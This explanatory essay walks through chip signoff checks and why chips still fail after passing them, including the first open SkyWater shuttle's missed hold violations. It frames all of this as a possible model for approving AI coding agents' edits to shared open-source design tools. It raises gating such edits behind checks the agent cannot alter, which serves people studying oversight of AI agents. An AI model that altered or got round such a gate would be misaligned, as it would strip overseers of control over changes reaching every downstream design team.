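# Chip signoff checks as a model for approving AI agents' changes to shared design tools

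## What happens between a finished chip design and the factory?

Engineers write down what a digital chip should do, and software turns that text into a layout, a file of the exact shapes that a factory will print onto silicon, layer by layer. Releasing this file to the factory is called tape-out. Before tape-out, the design must pass signoff, a fixed set of automated checks, or get a formal waiver for each failure. The programs that draw the layout, and most of those that check it, are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools. In 2026, researchers reported AI agents that rewrite the source code of some widely used EDA tools with little human oversight.

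### From written description to layout file

A small encryption circuit can serve as the example. Silicon Sprint's *Module 4*, a course tutorial, covers the last stages of work on a block that performs AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, in a 130-nanometre process from the American chip manufacturer SkyWater. (A process is one factory recipe for making chips. Smaller numbers mean newer recipes and denser chips.)

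Engineers first write the block in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The code specifies what each register, a small store of bits, should hold after every clock tick, but not where anything sits on the silicon. Engineers call this level of description the register-transfer level, or RTL. They also set targets, chiefly the clock speed, which here is 40 MHz, or one tick every 25 nanoseconds.

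Synthesis converts the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of standard cells and the connections between them. Standard cells are ready-made circuits from a library, such as a gate that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, divide synthesis into logic optimisation, which makes the circuit smaller or shallower without changing the function it computes, and technology mapping, which then implements the circuit with cells from the library. Both problems are NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that finds the best answer in reasonable time for every large circuit. The tools therefore use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually give a good answer. The agents try to improve these heuristics, because better ones give smaller or faster chips.

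The physical steps come next, in roughly the order that OpenROAD's documentation gives for its own software.

- **Floorplanning** fixes the chip's area, the position of its pins and the metal grid that carries power.
- **Placement** gives every cell a position, first roughly, with connected cells near one another, and then exactly, on a grid and without overlaps.
- **Clock distribution** builds a branching network of buffers (small amplifiers) so that each tick reaches all the registers at nearly the same moment. The AES block has 2,995 register cells, and its clock network needs 549 buffers and 90 inverters to reach them.
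- **Routing** draws the metal wires, first as a plan of the regions each wire will cross and then as exact shapes on several layers.
- **Finishing** fills the gaps between cells, calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of the wires as drawn, and writes out the layout file, in a format called GDSII, for the final checks.

The finished layout of the AES block contains 135,258 cells. Fewer than 20,000 do logic or store bits. Another 97,238 are filler, which keeps the power rails continuous and the surface even when the factory polishes the wafer. The rest are buffers and other electrical support cells. Software selected and positioned almost all of the cells. The block is tiny by industrial standards but still too large for anyone to proofread by eye, so confidence in the layout has to come from the tools that made it and the checks that follow.

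### Who supplies what

The company that designs a chip often owns no factory. Lapedus notes in *Foundryecosystem Report* that many suppliers of AI chips are "fabless" and rely on foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The design company supplies the circuit and its targets, runs the tools, and normally bears the loss if the design is wrong.

For each manufacturing process, the foundry issues a process design kit (PDK), a package of cell libraries, electrical models and manufacturing rules that the design tools need. Foundries keep many of these kits confidential. According to OpenROAD's documentation, the project tests its software against kits from GlobalFoundries, Intel and TSMC that it cannot share because of non-disclosure agreements. SkyWater's 130-nanometre kit and a 180-nanometre kit from GlobalFoundries are public.

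EDA vendors supply the software. In *Intro, Logistics, and OpenROAD*, a lecture for a course at the University of California San Diego, Kahng (2026) names Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens as the commercial suppliers and says their licence terms do not let customers benchmark the tools. Outsiders also cannot read or edit the source code of these products, so the agents of 2026 worked on open-source tools, whose code anyone may change.

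### Why a late mistake costs so much

The layout file defines the photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The factory prints every copy of the chip through these masks, so a mistake in the layout appears in every copy. Unlike a software company, which can send out a correction overnight, a chip company has to correct the layout, pay for new masks (at least for the layers that changed) and wait for another manufacturing run.

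A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars, and the chip takes roughly six months to come back, according to a February 2025 Reuters report on OpenAI's plans for its own chip, which ran in The Edge Malaysia as *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*. The summary in Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* adds that the first attempt may not work, in which case the company would have to find the fault and tape out again. OpenAI says that Jalapeño, an AI chip it developed with Broadcom, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes that no comparable chip has gone faster. Repeating the six-month factory stage once would add two-thirds to that schedule.

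Less money is at stake at the cheap end of the market, but the wait is no shorter. wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing* advertised 1,000 copies of a very small 180-nanometre design for $2,000 at its early-booking price, on a manufacturing run shared by many customers. Customers need a clean layout file by 16 December 2026 to join the run. A customer who finds a mistake the day after has to wait for the next one, as OpenAI would.

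### OpenROAD, Yosys and ABC

Three open-source projects, used in sequence, cover the route from RTL to layout. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), which compares open and commercial software for particle-physics chips, uses them in the usual way, with Yosys and ABC for synthesis, then OpenROAD for placement and routing.

Yosys reads the Verilog. It concentrates on the higher-level part of synthesis and calls ABC to optimise individual gates. According to its documentation, YosysHQ's *What is Yosys*, hobbyists, companies and universities all use the program, and YosysHQ employs many of the core developers.

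ABC comes from the Berkeley Logic Synthesis and Verification Group at the University of California, Berkeley. The group's *Going Places with ABC* puts it between the RTL and the physical layout, where it both synthesises and verifies circuits. Yu and Ren call it the most widely used open-source platform for research in the field, and count about 850,000 lines of code in the public version. Many people who depend on ABC never chose it, because it was installed with Yosys or with a package that contains Yosys.

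OpenROAD does the physical steps. According to UC San Diego's *Open source semiconductor chip design tool celebrates success*, the university led the project from its launch in June 2018, with $17.2 million from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The aim was to produce a complete layout within 24 hours with no human in the loop. A nonprofit, the OpenROAD Initiative, now governs the software. Google joined the nonprofit in August and took a seat on its board. Google (2026) says that under this governance no single company has outsized control over the code. Kahng counts more than 38,000 recorded changes to OpenROAD by 176 contributors.

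Many users use these tools through a larger package, such as OpenLane or OpenROAD-flow-scripts. *Physical Design of UET-RVMCU* (2026), on the layout of a small microcontroller, describes OpenLane as a wrapper around tools from OpenROAD, YosysHQ and a third project. OpenROAD-flow-scripts is OpenROAD's own ready-made sequence of steps.

In late November 2026, OpenROAD's documentation still listed "over 600" tapeouts, but it described them in two different ways. In one passage, they cover technologies down to 12 nanometres. In another, they are designs in the public 130- and 180-nanometre kits, made through shared manufacturing programmes, most prominently one that Google sponsored. The second description is more specific, and it suggests that most of the tapeouts were small designs in old processes.

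Google says OpenROAD's users include thousands of students, researchers and startups. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a student chip designed with open-source tools at the Technical University of Denmark in spring 2026, and a course at KTH in Stockholm that used commercial tools for a 22-nanometre design. Industry uses OpenROAD too, but often for something short of a finished layout. Kahng describes large cloud companies and startups that run it many times to compare possible designs, and teams that use it for estimates in processes as advanced as 2 nanometres, far beyond those in which it produces layouts for manufacture. Antmicro (2026), an engineering firm, reports growing industrial use and has been making OpenROAD faster and adding features for its customers, especially for large and complex designs. A harmful change to OpenROAD today would probably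 affect a university course or a startup before the maker of a leading AI chip, though a bad estimate can also mislead a large company about which chip to build.

### Changing a design and changing a tool

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, work on a software project. The agent opens files, edits them and runs commands, then returns the output to the model, which produces the next edit. A diff is a proposed change to source code that specifies which lines to delete, which to insert and where, in a form a computer can apply. Submitting a diff means proposing it for inclusion in the project. In an ordinary open-source project, a maintainer, someone with authority over the code, accepts or rejects the diff. An accepted diff reaches everyone who installs the next version.

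In *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents*, Ghose, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a fixed copy of OpenROAD. The agent applied its diffs, compiled the modified program and ran it on test designs, all "with minimal human oversight". Yu and Ren had agents work on ABC in a similar way. Kahng, who co-authored the OpenROAD paper and sits on the OpenROAD Initiative's board, describes the goal as "Agents as tool makers, not just tool users".

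It is easy to confuse making a design tool with using one, because chip designs and design tools are both code that engineers edit, test and release. Timing analysis of the AES block found several overloaded gates and two signal paths with thin margins. The remedy in Silicon Sprint's tutorial is to insert fourteen extra buffers at points that the engineer lists by name. This is a change to a design, so a misplaced buffer makes one chip worse, and that chip belongs to the people who made the edit.

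OpenROAD also has a module, the resizer, that automatically inserts buffers and resizes cells. It is one of three modules that Ghose and colleagues allowed their agent to modify. An edit to the resizer damages no chip by itself, but it can alter the buffers in any design later built with the new version, even if the designers don't know about the edit. Designs also inherit faults that OpenROAD already has. For example, the designs in *HighTide* (2026), a collection of test circuits for comparing tools, take on any limitations of OpenROAD when they go through its flow.

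This reach has limits. A new version of a tool cannot alter a finished chip, a team can stay on the old version, and the same RTL can often go through a different set of tools. But a design team that upgrades gets the change along with everything else in the release, and has little reason to look for it.

The industry built signoff to stop bad designs, whereas the agents edit the design tools. Could a similar gate block an agent's change to a shared design tool until the change passes a check, if the agent could not alter the gate's rules, test data or checking code? Could this gate replace having people occasionally read a sample of the changes?

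## What do the signoff checks compute, and who writes their rules?

Every signoff check compares the finished design with a reference, such as a table of geometric rules, an intended circuit or a target speed. The foundry writes the geometric rules, and a design team cannot change them. The team supplies the intended circuit and the target speed. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence in some checks than in others, depending on each program's inputs and how it uses them.

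### Design rule checking

Design rule checking (DRC) takes the layout file and a rule file and lists the places where the drawn shapes break a rule. The rules reflect what the factory can print. A wire drawn too thin may come out with a break in it, and two wires drawn too close together may merge.

SkyWater publishes the rules for the process that the AES block uses. In SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules*, the minimum width of a wire on metal 1, the first metal layer, is 0.140 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The minimum gap between two such wires is also 0.140 micrometres. Nearly all shapes must also lie on a grid with steps of 0.005 micrometres. (The table prints this unit as millimetres, which must be a slip, since no wire of the minimum width would fit on so coarse a grid.)

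A straight metal-1 wire that is 0.140 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres long passes. If one of its long edges moves inward by a single grid step, the wire is 0.135 micrometres wide and fails. Likewise, a gap of 0.140 micrometres between two wires passes, but a gap of 0.135 micrometres fails.

A rule file turns the table into code. FOSS EDA Tools' *SKY130 DRC runset* (2020), an open rule file based on SkyWater's published table, checks the width rule with the instruction `m1.width(0.14, euclidian)`. KLayout, an open-source program for viewing and checking layouts, can run this file. It collects the shapes on metal 1, joins those that touch, and measures the distance between opposite edges of each shape. KLayout's *Design Rule Checks (DRC) Basics* explains that a width check outputs a set of edge pairs, which mark where a shape is too narrow. If the set is empty, the layout passes that rule.

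Other rules need more steps because the limit depends on the surroundings. Very wide metal needs a gap of 0.280 micrometres, twice the usual one. To find wide metal, the open rule file moves every edge inward by 1.5 micrometres, which erases anything narrower than 3 micrometres, and then moves the remaining edges back out. Two thin wires 0.2 micrometres apart therefore pass, but the layout fails if a designer widens one of them to 4 micrometres and keeps the same gap. Each piece of metal 1 must also have an area of at least 0.083 square micrometres. A stub of 0.140 by 0.500 micrometres has a legal width but fails because its area is only 0.070 square micrometres.

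Silicon Sprint ran DRC on the AES block with two programs, Magic and KLayout, because each applies a different subset of the rules. Neither found a violation. One step earlier, the tutorial also had each program write its own layout file, then subtracted one file from the other. Any leftover shape would have meant that the programs had interpreted the design differently, but there were none.

### Layout versus schematic

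A layout can obey every geometric rule and still implement the wrong circuit. Layout-versus-schematic comparison (LVS) works out which circuit the shapes form and compares it with the team's intended netlist.

KLayout's *Layout vs. Schematic (LVS) Overview* describes the first half of the job, extraction, in which the program builds a netlist purely from the polygons in the layout. A transistor exists wherever a strip of polysilicon, the material of the transistor's control terminal, crosses an active region of the silicon. Touching shapes on the same layer conduct to each other, so they belong to one net, a set of points that are electrically a single wire. Overlapping shapes on different layers also belong to one net if the process connects those layers.

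The second half is matching, in which the program checks whether the two netlists are the same graph. KLayout's *LVS Compare* uses the example of an inverter, a gate that outputs the opposite of its input. The inverter has two transistors and four nets: input, output, supply and ground. One transistor connects the output to the supply, the other connects the output to ground, and the input controls both.

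For each net, the program lists the nets it can reach by crossing one transistor. From the inverter's input, it reaches the output twice (once through each transistor), the supply once and ground once. No other net in the inverter has this pattern, so the input in the layout must correspond to the input in the intended netlist. This first pair determines the other three pairs. In a large circuit, the program keeps matching nets this way until only ambiguous cases remain, usually in symmetrical structures such as clock networks. There it tries a pairing, follows the consequences, and goes back to try another if it finds a contradiction.

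Suppose a stray strip of metal 1, 0.140 micrometres wide, joins the inverter's input wire to its output wire. This short circuit stops the inverter from working. DRC reports no error, because the wires and the strip form a single piece of metal with a legal width and no gap to measure. LVS, however, treats the touching shapes as one net. The layout and the intended circuit both have two transistors, but the layout now has three nets instead of four. The merged net controls both transistors and also connects to their output side, which no net in the intended circuit does, so the comparison fails.

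The AES tutorial uses Netgen, an open-source comparison program. According to documentation at Oklahoma State University, Netgen reports the number of devices and nets in each circuit before it tries to match them. One net too few suggests a short, and one too many suggests a broken wire. Silicon Sprint got the message "Circuits match uniquely" for the AES block, which has more than 27,000 nets.

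The settings of the LVS comparison leave room for error. The program matches nets mainly by their pattern of connections, not their names, so it can pass a chip whose pads connect to the wrong signals unless the engineer requests an additional label check. Engineers can also declare two nets identical by hand to help find the cause of a failure, but KLayout's documentation warns them to remove these declarations before the final run because they may hide real errors. Other settings allow a tolerance on a component's size or ignore a size altogether. Large blocks that someone else has already verified can be treated as black boxes, whose contents LVS does not examine.

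A more basic limit is that LVS does not check whether the netlist still does what the engineers wrote in the RTL. The buffers that the engineers added to the AES block after routing appear on both sides of the LVS comparison, so the reference netlist already included these late edits. The match proves only that the drawing agrees with that netlist.

### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking compares two versions of a circuit, such as the RTL and the netlist after synthesis. It either proves that they compute the same function or produces an input for which they differ. The checker pairs each register in one version with the corresponding register in the other, so that it only has to compare the logic between registers, one piece at a time. For each piece, it builds a combined circuit that outputs 1 whenever the two versions disagree, and searches for an input that produces a 1. Suppose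 the RTL specifies "not (a and b)" and synthesis produces "(not a) or (not b)". No values of a and b make these disagree, so they are equivalent. If a faulty tool had produced "(not a) and (not b)", the checker could return a = 1, b = 0 as a counterexample, because the RTL gives 1 for that input and the netlist gives 0.

Logic with two inputs has only four cases, which a person can try by hand. With 64 inputs there are 2^64 cases, about 18 billion billion, and a computer trying a billion per second would need almost 600 years. Equivalence checkers instead reason about the formulas, which lets them rule out huge groups of inputs at once. A completed equivalence proof covers every possible input, unlike a simulation, which covers only the inputs somebody chose to run.

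Commercial tools for equivalence checking include Synopsys's Formality and Cadence's Conformal, according to AnySilicon's *The Ultimate Signoff (TapeOut) Checklist*. Silicon Sprint also lists an equivalence step, using a Yosys tool called EQY, but its final summary shows passes only for antenna rules, LVS and DRC.

An equivalence check cannot catch mistakes in the reference version. If an engineer mistypes a constant in the RTL of the AES block, synthesis will reproduce the mistake, and the checker will prove that the two versions match. Teams look for such mistakes by simulating the RTL and comparing the results with the specification. Engineers also choose which inputs the checker holds constant, such as the one that puts the chip into a test mode, and the proof does not apply when those inputs change.

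### Static timing analysis

Correct logic can still be too slow. The logic between two registers must compute the next value within one clock period, the time from one clock tick to the next. A register's input must also stay steady for a short time before the tick, called the setup time, and for a short time after it, called the hold time. If the input changes during this window, the register may store the wrong value.

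Static timing analysis (STA) adds up delays without simulating the chip, so nobody has to think up the input that would trigger the slowest path. The cell delays come from the library in the foundry's kit, and the wire delays come from the finished layout. For the AES block, Silicon Sprint used a program to cut the wiring into 161,601 segments and calculate the resistance and capacitance of each. The timing program then identifies the paths through the design. It calculates the earliest and latest times data can arrive at the end of each path and compares them with the times the data has to arrive, according to LibreLane's *Achieving Timing Closure*, part of the manual for the software flow that the tutorial uses.

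The University of Washington lecture *Static Timing Analysis* (2026) defines setup slack as the required time minus the arrival time. Suppose the clock ticks every 1.00 nanoseconds (ns). The first register takes 0.08 ns to put out its value after a tick, the logic takes 0.85 ns, and the second register has a setup time of 0.05 ns. If the tick reaches both registers at the same time, the sums are as follows.

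| | Logic as planned (ns) | Logic 10% slower (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| Register delay | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Logic delay | 0.85 | 0.935 |
| Data arrives at | 0.93 | 1.015 |
| Data required by (1.00 − 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Setup slack** | **+0.02** | **−0.065** |

The planned circuit passes with 2% of the clock period to spare, and the slower one fails. The slower circuit would have zero slack, and so just pass, if the clock ticked every 1.065 ns, which would run the chip at about 939 MHz instead of 1,000 MHz. A company that finds a setup problem in finished chips may therefore still be able to sell them as a slower model.

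In a hold violation, a signal arrives too early rather than too late, and changing the clock speed doesn't help. Suppose two registers are separated by only 0.01 ns of logic, the first has a delay of 0.08 ns, and the second has a hold time of 0.03 ns. Uneven clock wiring makes each tick reach the second register 0.10 ns after the first. The first register's new value reaches the second 0.09 ns after the first register's tick, but the second register's old input must stay in place until 0.13 ns, which is its tick at 0.10 ns plus the hold time. For hold, the lecture reverses the subtraction to arrival minus required time, so the slack is 0.09 − 0.13 = −0.04 ns. The second register may store the new value one tick too early, or store an unpredictable value.

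Doubling the clock period to 2.00 ns would change none of these numbers, because both registers respond to the same tick and the time until the next one doesn't matter. UMBC's *Timing Violations*, a university teaching page, therefore gives a condition for hold violations that includes the path delay and the hold time but not the clock period. Designers can fix a hold violation by slowing the path. In the example, a buffer with a delay of 0.05 ns would bring the slack to +0.01 ns. But they can't add a buffer to a finished chip, so a chip with a real hold violation can fail at every clock speed.

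### Why a design has to pass in every corner

The delays vary because transistors from the same factory come out somewhat faster or slower, and each chip's speed also changes with its temperature and supply voltage. Engineers therefore repeat the timing analysis at several extreme combinations of these conditions, which they call corners. The AES block has nine corners, which pair each of three combinations of transistor speed, temperature and voltage with each of three estimates of the wires' resistance and capacitance. Silicon Sprint reports these results for the highest wire estimate, with a clock period of 25 ns, before the engineers added their buffers.

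| Corner | Setup slack (ns) | Hold slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow transistors, 100 °C, 1.60 V | 0.965 | 0.604 |
| Typical transistors, 25 °C, 1.80 V | 8.234 | 0.224 |
| Fast transistors, −40 °C, 1.95 V | 9.310 | 0.098 |

Setup slack is smallest when the chip is slow, because data may arrive too late, and hold slack is smallest when the chip is fast, because data may arrive too early. An engineer who checked only the typical corner would see more than 8 ns of setup slack and miss that a hot, slow chip has less than 1 ns. Averaging over the corners wouldn't help either, because a customer who gets a slow chip gains nothing from the slack in a fast one. The layout therefore has to pass in each corner separately.

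The engineers added buffers because of thin margins such as this 0.098 ns, which wiring in the larger chip around the block could use up. With the buffers, the smallest hold slack in any corner was 0.132 ns, and the smallest setup slack was practically unchanged. The nine corners are still only a sample of the possible conditions. For example, none combines slow transistors with low temperature.

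### Antenna, voltage-drop and electromigration checks

Three smaller checks deal with physical damage and power supply.

**Antenna checks** concern damage during manufacturing. Metal wires can collect electric charge in the factory, and if a wire is already connected to a transistor's gate, the charge can escape through the gate's very thin insulation and destroy it. The check divides the area of the metal by the area of the gates connected to it, and each foundry sets its own limit on this ratio. In an example on the site of Coriolis, an open-source layout project, the limit is 500, so two gates of one square micrometre each can have up to 1,000 square micrometres of metal connected to them. GF180MCU PDK's *Antenna Ratio Rules*, the manual for GlobalFoundries' public 180-nanometre process, suggests either adding a diode or breaking the wire close to the gate and continuing it on a higher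 metal layer. The AES block contains 959 antenna cells.

**Voltage-drop checks** calculate how much voltage the power grid loses between the supply and the cells. Cells that get too little voltage slow down or fail. In the AES block, the worst loss was 0.8 millivolts out of 1.6 volts, or 0.05%, and Silicon Sprint gives the usual industry limit as 2% to 5%. This was a static analysis, which assumes a steady current. A dynamic analysis also looks at brief dips when many cells switch at once. AnySilicon's checklist includes both kinds.

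**Electromigration checks** compare the current in each wire with a limit, because current gradually moves the wire's metal atoms until the wire breaks or touches its neighbour. Power wires are the harder case because their current always flows in the same direction, while the current in signal wires reverses, which partly undoes the damage.

Voltage drop and electromigration both depend on how much the circuit switches. The layout does not contain this information, so the design team has to supply or assume it.

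### The foundry's rule file

The most detailed public account of how a foundry writes its DRC rule file is *What Does Design Rule Signoff Really Mean* (2011), an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design. It is fairly old, and its author, Michael White, had a commercial interest in the subject as a marketing director at Mentor Graphics, which sold the checking program Calibre. White says a foundry developing a new process starts with the rule file from the last one, because that file has already been proven on hundreds or thousands of designs. The foundry then picks one checking program to work with. Its engineers draw test designs, run the rules on them, study the errors and revise the rules, then repeat with new test designs until the people responsible for the process are satisfied. They may also manufacture some of the test designs. The resulting rule file is specific to that program,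 and the two together define what the foundry accepts. Other programs must reproduce the same results before the foundry certifies them.

White's employer benefited from the idea that customers should buy the program their foundry uses. But White also concedes that test designs never cover everything customers will draw, so the foundry keeps changing the rules and the code that implements them for as long as the process is in use.

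SkyWater's written rules and the code that checks them are both public, so readers can compare the two. SkyWater PDK marks some rules as guidelines that DRC does not check, including the layout guidelines against electromigration. The open rule file from FOSS EDA Tools leaves out more, and comments in the code explain some of the gaps, in a few cases with the words "not coded because not understandable". The checks on the transistor layers are off by default. Another switch is supposed to choose between aluminium and copper wiring, but the code tests it with a single equals sign. In the programming language Ruby, that assigns a value instead of comparing two, so the aluminium rules run whichever option the user picks. This does no harm to a team that wants aluminium, but it shows that rule files can have bugs like any other software.

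Designers can also influence which rules apply to their shapes. Metal 1 normally has to extend at least 0.030 micrometres beyond a contact (a vertical connection to the layer below), but in six cells that SkyWater lists by name, 0.005 is enough. The open rule file identifies these cells by their names, and designers name their own cells. Other exceptions depend on marker layers, which are shapes that designers draw to label an area. Inside the marker for standard cells, the minimum width of a transistor's channel falls from 0.42 to 0.36 micrometres. Designers need SkyWater's approval to use one such marker, the "core" layer, but SkyWater notes that DRC does not check for this approval, so a person has to.

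Despite these gaps, a foundry can repeat DRC on the file a customer sends, whatever the customer reported, because the check needs only the layout file and the rule file. The foundry also has its own reason to check, since layouts with violations can contaminate the production line, according to KLayout. Manufacturers usually reject such layouts, although a customer can sometimes obtain a waiver.

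### The design team's timing constraints

A foundry could not repeat the timing analysis in the same way, because a layout file doesn't contain the target clock speed. The design team writes that target in a separate set of timing constraints. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC), the designer is responsible for correctly specifying the clock period and the delays of external circuits. The software then checks the design against whatever the designer specified.

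A timing report in VLSIDA's *sta reports*, a teaching page, shows how much the result depends on these constraints. The program starts with a clock period of 10.00 ns and subtracts 0.25 ns for clock uncertainty and 2.00 ns for delay outside the chip, which leaves 7.75 ns. The data arrives after 1.74 ns, so the report gives a slack of 6.01 ns and marks the path as met. The arrival time comes from calculated delays in the clock network and the cells, but an engineer entered the clock period, the uncertainty and the outside delay. If the outside circuit really needs 9 ns, the true slack is −0.99 ns, and the report will still mark the path as met.

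Engineers can also exclude a path from the timing analysis by declaring it a false path, which means it never carries a signal that matters. They also have to declare which paths may take more than one clock cycle. Without these exceptions, the tools would waste area and power speeding up paths that are already fast enough. But a path wrongly declared false gets no timing check in any corner. AnySilicon therefore treats validating the constraints as a separate signoff task from meeting them.

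The team entered the AES block's clock period, 25 ns, in the project's configuration file. The constraints for the final analysis are in another project file. At 25 ns, the smallest setup slack was 0.965 ns. If the team had entered 24 ns, the same layout would have failed by about 0.035 ns.

The team also decides what to do about the results. After the repairs, the slow corner still showed one output driving too much capacitance and two signals that changed too slowly. Silicon Sprint acknowledges that the buffers fixed most, but not all, of these violations, yet still declares the design ready for the physical checks. That may well be reasonable for a teaching example, but the team that designed the block made the decision alone.

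### Which checks are independent of the designer?

| Check | What it compares the design with | Who supplies this | What the design team can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC and antenna | Geometric rules | Foundry | Cell names, marker layers, requests for waivers |
| LVS | Intended netlist | Design team and its tools | Declared matches, tolerances, black boxes |
| Equivalence checking | Usually the RTL | Design team | The reference itself, inputs held constant |
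| STA | Clock period and other constraints | Design team, with cell delays from the foundry's kit | Clock speed, external delays, excluded paths |
| Voltage drop and electromigration | Limits on voltage loss and current | Foundry or industry custom | Assumptions about how busy the circuit is |

Only DRC and the antenna check are fully independent of the designer, and even they depend on the foundry running the rules itself or trusting the customer's run. The other checks use an independent calculation, but the design team supplies part of the input. The team cannot change the arithmetic of a timing analysis or the logic of an equivalence proof, and it has little influence on the cell delays, but it chooses what the design is checked against.

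This division is hard to avoid. Whether a wire 0.135 micrometres wide will print reliably depends on the factory, so the foundry can write that rule without knowing anything about the chip. But how fast the chip should run and what it should compute depend on what its designers want. An outsider can check that the team has stated these aims and that the layout meets them, but cannot supply the aims.

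## Why do some chips fail after passing signoff?

Most new chips need more than one manufacturing run before they are good enough to sell. Engineers call each repeat run a respin, and a chip that needs none a first-silicon success. Because designs go through signoff first, a respin usually means the checks missed a fault, or somebody knew about it and let it through.

### How often first silicon works

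These numbers usually come from a survey that Siemens, one of the three big EDA vendors, publishes every two years with Wilson Research Group, an outside research firm. In the newest edition, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who work on fixed-circuit chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2022) reports a figure of about 24% for 2022 and about 30% for the twenty years before that.

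Chance alone can't explain the drop of more than nine percentage points since 2024, even though the 2026 sample was small. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, but 284 of them work on FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can reprogram after manufacture. That leaves 320 people, and 5% of them is 16. In a random sample of 320, chance would move a 5% result by about 2.4 percentage points either way.

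A change in who answered the survey could explain some of the fall. The 2026 sample contains an especially large number of people from processor, graphics and AI accelerator projects, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens also recruited from industry lists, including the members of its own training site, until 2022, but since 2024 a sample provider has supplied people who pass screening questions, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). Siemens therefore advises against exact comparisons between samples from before and after the change, but regards 2024 and 2026 as comparable with each other. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described the 2024 sample as drawn from "multiple acquired industry lists", which sounds like the old method. If that description is right, the fall from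 14.4% to 5% also compares samples recruited in different ways.

Siemens sells verification software and benefits if people believe chips are getting harder to verify. Wilson Research Group ran the 2024 survey, but Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Siemens left its own customer list out of the sample to limit bias. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presents the results, also cautions that the 2026 study does not establish that any single factor lowers first-silicon success.

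Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that has budgeted for a second run has less reason to delay the first while it looks for the last bug. The 5% figure is therefore good evidence that first silicon rarely goes straight into production, but weaker evidence that engineers have become worse at checking.

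### What the respins correct

Logic and functional errors, where the chip does the wrong thing, were still a major cause of failure in 2026. Siemens also names firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing as causes. In the 2022 edition, about half of the failures involved logic or functional flaws, Foster told SemiWiki. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists analogue circuits, power, clocking and manufacturing yield next. The shares add up to more than 100% because one respin can have several causes. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that by 2024 logic errors were still the most common cause but were stable or falling, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were rising.

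Siemens also asked in 2022 what caused the logic errors. Respondents most often cited design mistakes, and many blamed specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. Schirrmeister attributes 70% of respins in the 2024 survey to "design errors due to changes in the spec". Siemens counted design errors and changed specifications separately in 2022, so the 70% figure may combine the two.

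### Four ways past the checks

The survey classifies respins by what was broken in the chip, not by how the fault got past signoff. That can happen in roughly four ways: the specification was wrong, no rule covered the fault, a check ran with wrong inputs, or somebody waived the violation.

A **wrong specification** is probably the most common cause of these failures, given how often logic errors appear in the survey. Engineers assume the RTL is correct at signoff, so they have to find such errors beforehand, and they often run out of time. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification firm Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that on project after project his team finds mishandled error cases within two or three weeks of arriving.

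Sometimes **no rule covers the fault**. For example, a chip's firmware might switch off one block to save power while another block is waiting for a response from it. The chip then hangs, even though both blocks may meet their specifications. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes this pattern, in which every block is correct, the formal proofs succeed and the software starts up in emulation, but the product fails under real operating conditions. Manufacturing rules can also have gaps.

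A check can also run with **wrong inputs**, such as a mistaken delay for an outside circuit or poor estimates of wire delay, which make the result worthless even when the arithmetic is correct. The first open SkyWater chips failed this way.

With a **waived violation**, the check works and its report is correct, but someone decides to manufacture the chip anyway.

### The first open SkyWater shuttle

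A shuttle is a manufacturing run that many customers share. Google sponsored a series of shuttles at SkyWater for open-source designs, and a company called Efabless organised them. The first, MPW-1, carried 40 designs from the community, according to SkyWater. Efabless reported that more than half of the projects in the programme came from people who had never designed a chip before. Most participants used OpenLane, the package built around OpenROAD and Yosys.

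Each project sat inside Caravel, a ready-made surrounding design with a small management processor and the circuits that control the chip's pins. After power-up, the processor had to set each pin as an input or an output. It sent these settings through a shift register, a chain of registers that each pass their bit to the next at every clock tick. Such a chain has almost no logic between neighbouring registers, so data arrives quickly, which makes hold violations a particular danger.

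When the chips came back in 2021, Efabless had trouble controlling the pins and at first did not know why. Hackaday's *Remoticon 2021 Matt Venn Helps You Make ASICs* (2022) explains that the clock network was wrong, causing hold violations that the tools had not detected. The projects in the middle of the chips might have been working, but it was hard to find out without usable pins.

In *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects* (2021), Jeff DiCorpo of Efabless pointed out that more than 40 teams had delivered designs that passed DRC and that SkyWater could manufacture. But the timing check had missed problems. DiCorpo wrote that older versions of OpenLane "would show as being completed successfully but would still contain ...".

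Efabless's repairs are the best indication of what had gone wrong. It changed how OpenLane builds the clock network. It also fixed a problem with extracting the wires' resistance and capacitance and with finding timing violations after layout, according to Efabless' *Checking MPW Submissions for Timing Violations* (2021). It is unclear from the wording whether OpenLane had skipped part of this work or done it badly, but either way designers did not get a reliable timing analysis of the layout that went to the factory. Efabless also made sure that OpenLane would either correct a timing error or stop, as DiCorpo announced in *Update for OpenLANE Timing Issues and MPW-2 / 3* (2021). This suggests that the old version could continue past a violation even when it found one.

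The same package built the layouts and checked their timing, so its faults affected both jobs. DiCorpo thought the problem had probably hit the digital designs that nobody had checked with independent timing tools. A beginner whose run ended with a success message had no obvious reason to check the timing with another tool.

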